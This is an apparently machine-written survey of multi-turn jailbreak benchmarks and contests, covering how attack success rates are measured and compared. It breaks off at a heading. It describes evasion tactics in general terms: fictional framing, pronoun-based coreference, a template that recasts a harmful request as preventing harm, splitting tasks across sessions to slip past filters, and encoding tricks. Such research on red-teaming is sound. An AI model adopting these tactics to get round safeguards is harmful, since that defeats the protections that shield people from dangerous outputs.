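# Multi-turn jailbreak benchmarks and how their attacks differ from those of real users

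## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an attempt, successful or not, to make a language model produce output that its safeguards should block, such as instructions for committing a crime. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several messages, and the later ones build on the earlier conversation. Researchers test models with curated attacks, which they write, generate or select for a test collection, and they usually report the percentage that succeeded. People who use public chatbots also attempt jailbreaks on their own initiative. Whether a model that resists the curated attacks also resists these attempts depends partly on how similar the two are.

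Multi-turn attacks still work on current systems. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. No chatbot resisted fully, and success rates reached 88%. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, and studies differ on this.

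### Refusal training and filters

Some safeguards are trained into the model. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on human ratings and examples of good conduct, including examples of declining harmful requests. This is called refusal training. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they build attacks and train the model to handle them properly. But they need examples of a weakness before they can train against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse between developers and attackers.

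A filter is a program, separate from the model, that reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks the exchange if it finds something harmful. Crude filters look for forbidden words, while modern ones are trained models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the AI company Anthropic that checks each reply as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation so far. A first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The finished system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its predecessor examined messages and replies separately, and attackers got past it with replies that looked innocent without the question.

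Developers combine these layers because each one lets some attacks through. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

Refusal training and filters both work less well in long conversations. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often train models to refuse using short, single-turn exchanges. A filter that reads one message at a time may miss an attack because no single message is worth flagging. For this reason, *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, sorts filters by whether they read the current turn, the whole session, or several sessions together. An attacker can defeat a filter that reads only one session by splitting a task across separate conversations.

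### The attacker, the target and the judge

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. A single-turn attack uses one message, while a multi-turn attack uses more than one. In the standard description of a multi-turn attack, an attacker writes the messages, a target model answers them, and a judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another model or a written rule. The attacker tries to get the target model to fulfil a test behaviour, which is one harmful request from a fixed list.

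Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a test framework for such attacks, write the loop down as follows. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t. The target model M produces a reply r_t, and it does so in light of the history H_(t-1), which holds every earlier message and reply:

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

The new message and reply then become part of the history, and the judge scores the reply, or the whole conversation, against the test behaviour. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold and fails if the attacker first uses up the attempt budget, meaning the turns, retries, restarts or minutes the study allows. A single-turn attack is the same loop run once with an empty history. In many multi-turn attacks, the early replies are ordinary and harmless.

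The online game Gandalf, which Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned into an experiment in *Gandalf the Red*, is a harmless example. The developers put a password in a model's system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), and the player tries to get the password out. The test behaviour is "reveal the password". The judge is a simple check of whether the player has typed the correct password into a box.

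*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses a single-turn version of the game, in which the player sends one attack, gets one reply and then guesses the secret word. In a multi-turn version, the player could open with an unrelated word puzzle, get the model to set a few clues, and then steer the puzzle towards the secret word. The third message would look like a request for another clue if read alone, but the first two messages show that it is an attempt to get the password. By then, the conversation history also includes the model's own participation in the puzzle.

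Gandalf also shows how a filter differs from a judge. On one level of the game, a filter blocks any reply that contains the password, but a player can get past it by having the model spell the word backwards. The filter misses this during the conversation, but the judge correctly records a win afterwards. Harmful requests rarely have such a clear test of success, so a human or automated judge has to decide whether vague, partial or wrong instructions count, and judges disagree.

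### Fixed scripts and adaptive attacks

Some multi-turn attacks are fixed scripts, in which a program sends a prewritten list of user messages in order, whatever the target model replies. Others are adaptive, so the next message depends on the model's last reply. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of conversational testing in general. In static tests, all the inputs are set before the test begins, while in interactive tests, the model's replies affect later inputs.

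In the password game, if the model declines to play the puzzle, a fixed script still sends its request for another clue, which now makes no sense. A human player would try something else. A script therefore tends to understate what a determined person could do, particularly when its author wrote it against a different model. Its advantage is that every model faces exactly the same messages and anyone can easily rerun the test later. Adaptive attacks lose this advantage. Two target models never receive quite the same conversation, so a difference between their scores may partly reflect the attacker's luck or skill.

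Of the five published attacks that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, three plan all their messages in advance but can still rewrite a message that fails.

### From curated attacks to attacks in the wild

An in-the-wild attack is one that a user made or shared without a researcher asking for it. Sources of attacks range from in-the-wild to curated, depending on how much the researcher decides.

For the most curated attacks, researchers pay red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues used experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Each had half an hour to elicit an assigned behaviour. Machine-generated attacks are just as tightly controlled, because the researcher still picks the behaviour. A template or a language model writes the messages, which makes thousands of attacks affordable.

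Public contests fall somewhere in the middle. The organiser chooses the goal and the rules, while the players decide whether to take part, what to try and when to give up. By the time Pfister and colleagues wrote, more than a million people had played Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions another public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Contest players improvise as real users do, but they know they are playing, and most real users are not trying to extract a password.

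Prompts that users share in online communities come next. Researchers didn't set the goals of these prompts, but the prompts are still a selected sample because users chose which ones were worth sharing. Logged conversations are the least like laboratory attacks. They record ordinary chatbot use, including some jailbreak attempts, even clumsy ones that users abandoned after a single refusal. Such attempts seldom enter curated collections, because most of these keep only attacks that worked on some model.

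### HarmBench, the shared list of requests

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote *HarmBench* to give researchers a common list of requests for testing attacks, because they had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups, with little overlap, in earlier work on automated attacks. The list contains 510 requests, which HarmBench calls behaviours; 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. To write them, the team used a language model to condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, and several members then wrote requests by hand that they thought would break laws or widely held norms.

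The list covers seven kinds of harm: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a general category. Of the text behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 are requests that refer to an accompanying background passage. The team added this last group and the image-based one because a search engine can already answer many generic harmful questions, and a test should include some requests where a model would help more than a search engine. They set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and kept the other 410 for the final test, so that nobody would tune a method to the questions used to test it.

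HarmBench is a list of requests and contains no conversations, so each study supplies its own attacks and usually chooses its own subset of the list. Li and colleagues, who used paid red teamers, tested 240 behaviours and left out copyright; Zhang and colleagues tested 159. Two results "on HarmBench" may therefore involve different requests as well as different attacks. Averaging over the list also gives every behaviour the same weight, so reciting a copyrighted text counts as much as helping with a weapon.

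### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of things counted, which often aren't attacks, despite the name. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a critique of how the field uses these rates, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that an ASR usually gives the share of goals that attackers reached, and that researchers can raise it just by making a goal easier to reach. The original HarmBench formula instead gives the share of test messages that elicited a given behaviour.

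The Gandalf experiment illustrates how much the ASR depends on whether sessions, messages or players are counted. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 messages in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players, where a session is one player's work on one level. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the sessions ended with the player getting the password. The ASR would be 50% by session but about 6.5% by message, since a session contains nearly eight messages on average and at most one of them wins. By player, it could be as high as 100% if the wins were spread so that everyone beat at least one level.

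Studies of harmful requests make the same choice, often with several attackers per behaviour. In the study with paid red teamers, a behaviour counted as broken if any of up to three people succeeded, each with 30 minutes and no knowledge of the others' attempts. The second person stepped in when the first had only partly succeeded, and the third when a reviewer rejected an earlier success. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them worked. The red teamers broke more than 70% of behaviours, against defences whose developers had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. These figures measure the share of behaviours a small team could break, not the chance that one person's conversation would succeed, and the researchers warn against comparing the human and automated figures one to one.

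Cunningham and colleagues count successful attack methods per thousand messages. They asked red teamers to find methods of getting answers to eight dangerous questions, and called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Red teamers found 13 such methods in 695,000 messages against Anthropic's older filters, or about 0.019 per thousand. Against a filter that read replies in context, they found 2 in 226,000, or about 0.009 per thousand. Two finds are weak evidence that the rate halved. Comparing 0.009 per thousand with 70% also doesn't show that one system is thousands of times safer, because the first figure measures how much work it takes to find a broadly useful attack, and many people can use one such attack repeatedly.

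### One try or many

Language models usually involve some randomness, so a model can refuse a message once and answer the same message later. Attackers can exploit this by trying again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@1 as the expected share of test behaviours that a single try elicits, and ASR@N as the share elicited at least once in N tries.

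If each try on a behaviour has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 - (1 - p)^N

With p at 10%, at least one of ten tries succeeds 1 - 0.9^10 = 65% of the time. But a measured ASR@1 of 10% doesn't imply an ASR@10 of 65%, because the 10% is an average over behaviours whose success rates may differ. If the attack works every time on a tenth of the behaviours and never on the rest, ASR@10 is also 10%. Most real lists probably lie between these extremes. The table adds a middle case and, in the last column, a stricter rule that counts a behaviour only if every try works.

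| Chance of success per try | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | All ten tries succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every behaviour | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | close to 0% |
| 20% for half the behaviours, zero for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% | close to 0% |
| 100% for a tenth of the behaviours, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the rule in the last column, which measures how reliably an attack works, whereas ASR@N measures whether repeated attempts eventually succeed. A large N is useful to a developer worried about one patient attacker with a script. ASR@1 is more relevant for a user who tries once or twice and then stops.

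The ranking of attacks can change with N because the spread of chances differs between attacks. Feng and colleagues compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on HarmBench behaviours. The method that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They also used just 100 tries per behaviour to estimate the spread of chances and predict ASR@1000. Their predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

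Comparing success rates measured at different values of N has led to doubtful published conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study which reported that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%. The new attack had in effect 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the established one had a single try. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they sent unaltered harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting and reached a success rate of 83%. This is close to the 88% that the best of 17 elaborate jailbreak methods scored on the same model in an earlier study, although the two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not very informative.

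In multi-turn attacks, a "try" can mean a fresh conversation, a rewritten message in the middle of an old one, or a new attacker. A ten-turn conversation counted as one try may have given the attacker ten chances to get a harmful reply. The formula above does not apply to those ten chances because they are not independent. Each reply stays in the history, so an early refusal or concession can affect the rest of the conversation.

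## Attacks written by people in organised tests

Researchers collect many human-written attacks through organised tests, in which they set a goal, recruit people to pursue it and record their attempts. The attackers have included professional red teamers, university students, conference visitors and hackers seeking prize money.

### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

In 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, published Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a collection of successful attacks by their paid red teamers. The attacks targeted four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Other researchers have since replayed them against newer models.

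The red teamers worked in a chat window much like that of a public chatbot. They could choose among three randomness settings and send as many messages as they had time for, but they could not look inside the model or write part of its reply.

Red teamers made up to three half-hour attempts at each HarmBench behaviour, each by a different person, and rated their own results. A reviewer checked each full success, and a second reviewer checked any attempt by the third person. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified every conversation that had passed these checks, and the team discarded those it labelled harmless, which were 6% to 12% depending on the defence. The team did not give a behaviour to a second person after an outright failure, so some behaviours got only one half-hour attempt.

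The table gives the share of 240 behaviours that each kind of attack broke. The middle column combines the six automated single-turn attacks.

| Defence | Red teamers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | 0% (developers' own tests) |

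RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it is leading to harmful output. LAT trains the model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a reply and refuse. On RR, LAT and DERTA, whose workings are public, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks. The gap was smallest on DERTA, where the automated attacks already succeeded on two thirds of behaviours.

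CYGNET is a closed product of the security company Gray Swan. The zeros come from its developers, who may have given the model different standing instructions, so the 70.4% figure has no proper automated comparison. Li and colleagues also counted only the successes that came before CYGNET's defence detected something harmful. The public chat window ended the conversation at that point, but the red teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. Including the later successes would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

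Automated attacks poorly predicted which defence would best resist people. CYGNET had resisted all the automated attacks and RR had not, but the red teamers jailbroke CYGNET more often than RR. The average time for a successful attack did not follow the success rates either. It was 12.6 minutes against DERTA, the weakest defence, and 13.9 minutes against RR, the strongest.

About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one turn. Li and colleagues write that these attacks required several turns, but nobody asked the red teamers to try a single message first, so some of the same requests might have worked in one turn. The comparison with automated attacks cannot separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns, because the human attackers had several turns and the automated ones had one.

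Li and colleagues give further reasons not to compare the human and automated figures directly. Some automated attacks used the model's internals, which the red teamers could not see. The red teamers could vary the randomness, and the order of human and automated judging differed between the two groups. Human attacks also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. The human figures may still understate the danger from a malicious user because of the half-hour limit, since such a user probably cares about only a few requests and can spend days on them.

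A second experiment in the study targeted a model whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge through a technique called unlearning. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found half an hour too short for the 43 questions. The researchers therefore let them choose questions and take as long as they liked, and ended the experiment after 240 hours in total. The red teamers beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues advise against comparing this result with the HarmBench ones, since the time allowed, the questions and the grading all changed.

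#### What the public collection leaves out

MHJ contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of 5.4 per conversation. Each conversation comes with the red teamer's comments, the time taken, the randomness setting and a label for the main tactic, one of seven. Li and colleagues left out failed attacks, all the model's replies and, on legal advice, many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rates in the table imply about 685 successful attacks on HarmBench behaviours alone, so the public set is missing more than a fifth of them.

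Because MHJ leaves out failed attacks, nobody can use it to calculate how often a tactic works. It also leaves out the model's replies, so readers often have to guess why a red teamer changed course, and researchers who replay the messages are running a fixed script that someone improvised for a different model.

In a survey, the red teamers described adapting to each defence. RR started producing gibberish after certain words, and one such reply could spoil the rest of the conversation, so they started over and chose their words more carefully. One person relied heavily on a trick against CYGNET and found it nearly useless against LAT. Another mentioned a tactic that had worked well against DERTA and presumed that this was why the team no longer allowed it. MHJ therefore records what beat four defences under one project's rules, and other defences or rules might have produced a different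 mix of attacks.

### The Italian student challenge

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attacks as well as successful ones. In the study, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva 7B, an Italian and English model developed at the same university. Groups of students worked on nine tasks. Some involved harmful instructions, biased statements or private information. Others required the students to extract a hidden word or get the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt.

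The students produced 1,364 conversations of about three messages each, counting each branch separately. They succeeded in 185, or 13.6%. The researchers then labelled every conversation by hand with the techniques it contained, often several.

Students used impersonation and fictional scenarios far more often than any other family of techniques, in 51% of conversations, and succeeded in 15.1% of those. Success rates for the seven families ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation, which disguise the text of a request, to 17.2% for what the researchers call data poisoning, which here includes planting false premises and escalating gradually over several turns. When students simply asked, they succeeded 6.4% of the time. Trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by computer had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but students used them in only 51 conversations.

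The order of the families is weak evidence about which techniques work best. The top and bottom rates rest on 34 and 13 successes, and conversations with several labels count towards several families. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time at getting the model to break the arbitrary rule, so any technique they used often on that task would look effective. The most popular approach was not the most successful. There is little sign that longer conversations helped, since successful conversations averaged 3.02 messages, compared with 2.85 for all conversations.

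The researchers also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise these attacks from the user's messages alone. They used 91 successful attacks, leaving out tasks where malicious intent was hard to judge. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when given the researchers' list of techniques. Anyone who uses a model to search chatbot logs for attacks will probably miss some too.

### DEF CON and later contests

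In August 2023, DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public contest to test AI models. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a statement from the organisers on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

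Only some of the tasks were jailbreaks in the usual sense. Contestants could try to get instructions for spying on someone, but they could also earn points for getting the chatbot to give a wrong sum or invent a mountain range, errors that no safeguard exists to block. One task was to extract a hidden credit card number. Michigan Public (2023) spoke to a student who had told the chatbot that his name was the card number on file and then asked it for his name.

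*Generative Red Team Challenge* reports 17,469 conversations with an average of 9.4 messages. This count includes the model's replies, so the average is just under five turns. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, which is 42% of submissions and 15% of all conversations, although the organisers give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%. The 42% partly measures how well contestants judged their own attempts.

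Success also varied by task. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that graders accepted more than half of the submissions for the credit card task, 45% for legal misinformation, and 20% for getting the chatbot to excuse human rights violations. The contest's overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks people picked. The most popular was the credit card task, with 2,350 conversations, while the least popular had 191.

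At the 2024 DEF CON contest, contestants reported flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They had to find flaws that the model's published description did not mention, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A good entry in 2024 documented a pattern of failure, whereas in 2023 it was one successful conversation. Because the contests had different goals, comparing them cannot show whether models became easier or harder to attack.

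In another 2024 contest, at the machine-learning security conference SaTML, teams tried to extract secrets from models that other teams had defended. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 82% of failed chats contained a single user message, compared with 67% of successful ones, and that 15% of successful chats had four or more. Successful chats were longer on average, but this does not prove that extra turns caused the success, because attackers may continue chats that are going well. In MHJ, only about 8% of successes took a single message. The difference may arise because extracting secrets is a different task from eliciting harmful content, and because many SaTML teams sent large numbers of chats built on a common template, which suits single messages.

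More recent contests have continued to find weaknesses, mostly on tasks their organisers designed for the contest. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of these participants solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. On average, participants did somewhat better at making a model produce forbidden output (82.5%) than at extracting protected data (74.6%).

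Organisers now also test AI agents, which act as well as write text. In a contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, attackers got every model to perform every behaviour tested, many times over. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An attack on an agent succeeds when the agent does something harmful, so we can learn little from these results about who can persuade a chatbot to write harmful text.

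### Anthropic's bounty and public test

The tests described so far rewarded people for individual successes. Anthropic instead offered money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The company reasoned that someone without expertise would need help with many steps of making a weapon, so one answer would be of little use.

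*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which tested an early version of Anthropic's filters. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom were active, and asked them to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, plausibly between 3,200 and 7,400.

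None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. But the early filters were too strict for real use, since they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot.

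Sharma and colleagues also think that many of the successful answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

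The software developer Willison (2025) objected to the goal of a universal jailbreak, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results partly support him, since nine reports got past the filters on most of the questions. A partial jailbreak can be enough for someone who wants one dangerous fact, but it counts as a failure under the universal standard.

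In February 2025 Anthropic opened a test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. A post also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline, partly because its inventor had to supply some of the final answer. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

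Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as the number of participants, so the participant count may leave out people who tried but never passed it. Anthropic also announced the prize money only on the third day of the test. Nobody can tell whether the late successes came from the money, from practice or from more skilled attackers joining.

Cunningham and colleagues later repeated the bounty on newer filters, with different questions and payments in some rounds. Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 messages against one system. Against the final version, they found one in 198,000 messages and about 1,700 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest rate of any system tested, but one vulnerability is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 0.028 per thousand messages, and the oldest filters had a rate of 0.019. The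 long search is therefore better evidence of the final version's strength than the comparison of rates. Bounty participants can still miss what the most capable attackers would find. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system with five known vulnerabilities after considerable work with automated tools.

Expert attacks on deployed safeguards mostly use ciphers and other encodings. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, mainly from experienced red teamers, and 19 of them used these methods. In the Italian challenge, encoding and obfuscation appeared in only a tenth of conversations and had the lowest success rate of the seven attack families. This is probably because the students faced a small model without a separate filter, so they had less to gain from hiding their text.

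### Why the success rates do not compare

If red teamers elicit seven of ten harmful behaviours, the success rate per behaviour is 70%, whether they needed ten conversations or a hundred. MHJ leaves out the failed conversations, so readers can't use it to calculate the success rate per conversation.

The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of challenges solved. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attacks on Crucible, an online platform for security challenges. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. The rate per attempt falls when people persist. One user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, while the median user made 18. Without that user, the overall rate per attempt might have been around 2.4% against the same models.

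Small studies can produce high success rates because one attempt can include many turns, each a new chance to get a harmful reply. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants tried for up to 45 minutes to get harmful replies from language models. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, or 63%. Attempts averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest had 26.

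The table puts the main results together with the thing each one counts.

| Test | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MHJ, depending on the defence | Behaviours, with up to three people on each | 52% to 88% |
| Participatory study | Attempts of 1 to 26 turns | 63% |
| SaTML 2024 | Teams that extracted at least one secret | 54% |
| SaTML 2024 | Chats | 4% |
| Crucible | Challenges per user | 49% |
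| Crucible | Individual attempts | 2% |
| DEF CON 2023 | Submissions | 42% |
| DEF CON 2023 | Conversations | 15% |
| Italian challenge | Conversation branches | 14% |
| Anthropic's public test | Participants who passed all eight levels | 1% |

The Italian and DEF CON rates per conversation are almost equal, but this is a coincidence. The tasks, models and judges were all different, and DEF CON contestants could abandon a conversation without submitting it.

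A low success rate can also have nothing to do with the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty participants' messages to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% of the messages produced a harmful answer. The participants had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers often no longer contained what the grader was looking for. Safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and the full set of filters lowered it to 0.5%. Without the 16% baseline, a reader would credit the safeguards for attacks that would have failed anyway.

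One way around the problem is to measure what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, it found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage of unspecified attempts, but it applies to a competent attacker who has decided to spend the money and gives little indication of how often ordinary users jailbreak a model.

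### Pay, set goals and time limits

People in these tests behave differently from ordinary users because the organisers decide what counts as winning. Anthropic paid for answers that had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had no financial reason to look for better ones, and Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The automated grader also gave participants feedback that real attackers would lack, since someone following dangerous instructions would often find out whether the instructions were right only by trying them.

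People in organised tests are given goals, which lead them to attempt requests they would not otherwise make. Red teamers at Scale AI worked through assigned HarmBench behaviours. In Singapore, the organisers chose goals that reflected their policy concerns. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 participants in the 2026 edition looked for data leaks in AI applications. How often a request appears in such data depends on the task list, so it cannot show how often people make that request on their own.

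Time limits affect the form of an attack as well as its success. A DEF CON contestant who wanted to try all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each, which favours quick tricks. MHJ's half hour gives enough time for a slow build-up, and a two-month bounty gives enough to develop a new method. Ordinary users have no fixed limit, so they can give up after one refusal or keep coming back for a month.

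Contestants also risk little by failing, because they have permission to attack and organisers expect most attempts to fail. Anthropic notes that with real users it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger its filters, investigate them and repair a weakness once it appears. It did none of this during the public test, because it wanted participants to search for flaws in a fixed set of filters. This made the test easier than attacking the live product. MHJ's time limit, by contrast, makes its test harder for a patient attacker than real use would be, so no single correction would turn contest results into an estimate for real use.

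The participants were not typical users either, though not all of them were experts. MHJ's experienced red teamers were American or Canadian native English speakers with university degrees. On Crucible, 41% of participants never solved a challenge. The student with the credit card trick was studying cybersecurity, but after taking first place on the leaderboard he told Michigan Public that he had never worked with AI before.

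## Attacks written by templates and language models

Paid red teamers are slow and expensive, so most large collections of multi-turn attacks come from templates or language models. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model wrote 1,400 short dialogues for about $400, or about 29 cents each, and lists this cost as a drawback.

These collections usually start from a list of harmful requests, called intents, which are the same as the test behaviours in HarmBench. The collections differ in how each intent is turned into a conversation and in whether they include conversations that fail to jailbreak a model.

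### Filling in templates

RedQueen is the largest of the collections described here and one of the simplest to build. In *Red Queen* (2024), Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about 100 harmful actions in two ways. The model always refused to explain how to carry out an action, but it gave a definition 96% of the time when asked only what the action was. The researchers took this as a sign that the model reacts to the user's apparent purpose, so they wrote a template that hides a harmful purpose. In the template, the user claims that somebody else is planning the harm and asks for help preventing it.

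Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, turned the template into stories about users in five categories of occupation, such as police officers, and five categories of relationship, such as parents. The researchers made versions with three, four and five turns, and a single-turn version that combines all the user's messages into one. They count 40 scenarios, which fits ten stories in four lengths.

Each scenario has a gap for a harmful action. The researchers drew these actions from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions in 14 categories. They grouped similar questions by computer, picked 100 representative ones from each category, had GPT-4o reduce each question to the action it mentions, and checked the results by hand. Putting each of the 1,400 actions into each of the 40 scenarios makes 56,000 conversations. If the 40 scenarios are indeed ten stories in four lengths, a quarter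 of the conversations have only one turn.

A template is useful for controlled comparisons because every request appears in every story and at every length. But the 56,000 conversations use only ten stories, so they don't test a model against 56,000 different attacks. A developer could train a model to recognise the stories and get an excellent score without making it much safer against other attacks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on examples of this kind and reduced their attack's success rate to below 1%.

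### Dialogues from a prompted model

CoSafe also takes 100 questions from each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, but it uses GPT-4 to write a separate dialogue for each question. The dialogues test coreference, which means referring back to something by a pronoun or a vaguer phrase, as when someone discussing a bridge asks "how old is it?" The harmful question comes last and refers to an earlier turn in this way, so it looks less harmful when read alone. Every dialogue has three turns, and CoSafe evaluates only the reply to the final question.

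GPT-4's safeguards sometimes interfered, and the researchers then reworked the prompt by hand. GPT-4 also changed some of the questions it was meant to preserve. Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues and found three in which the final question had changed in meaning or become less aggressive. At that rate, about 84 of the 1,400 dialogues would have the same problem, but with a sample of 50, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 230.

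Yu and colleagues do not describe removing dialogues that fail as attacks, so CoSafe contains weak attacks as well as strong ones. Two of the five models they tested gave harmful replies less often to the dialogues than to the original single questions. Their headline "attack success rate" of 56%, for Llama 2, measures the fall in the replies' harmlessness scores when a dialogue replaced the single question, rather than the share of harmful replies, which was 39.4%.

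SafeDialBench is larger and more varied, with more than 4,000 dialogues of three to ten turns in Chinese and English. It covers 22 everyday scenarios, six areas of safety and seven kinds of attack. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models wrote the text of both SafeDialBench and CoSafe, but that the SafeDialBench conversations developed in interaction with a particular target model.

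Although a model wrote these dialogues, many of the underlying requests came from people. Yu and colleagues note that BeaverTails drew on an earlier Anthropic dataset of human red-teaming. RedQueen and CoSafe both draw on BeaverTails, so a model that does well on both has been tested on related questions.

### Conversations from attacker agents

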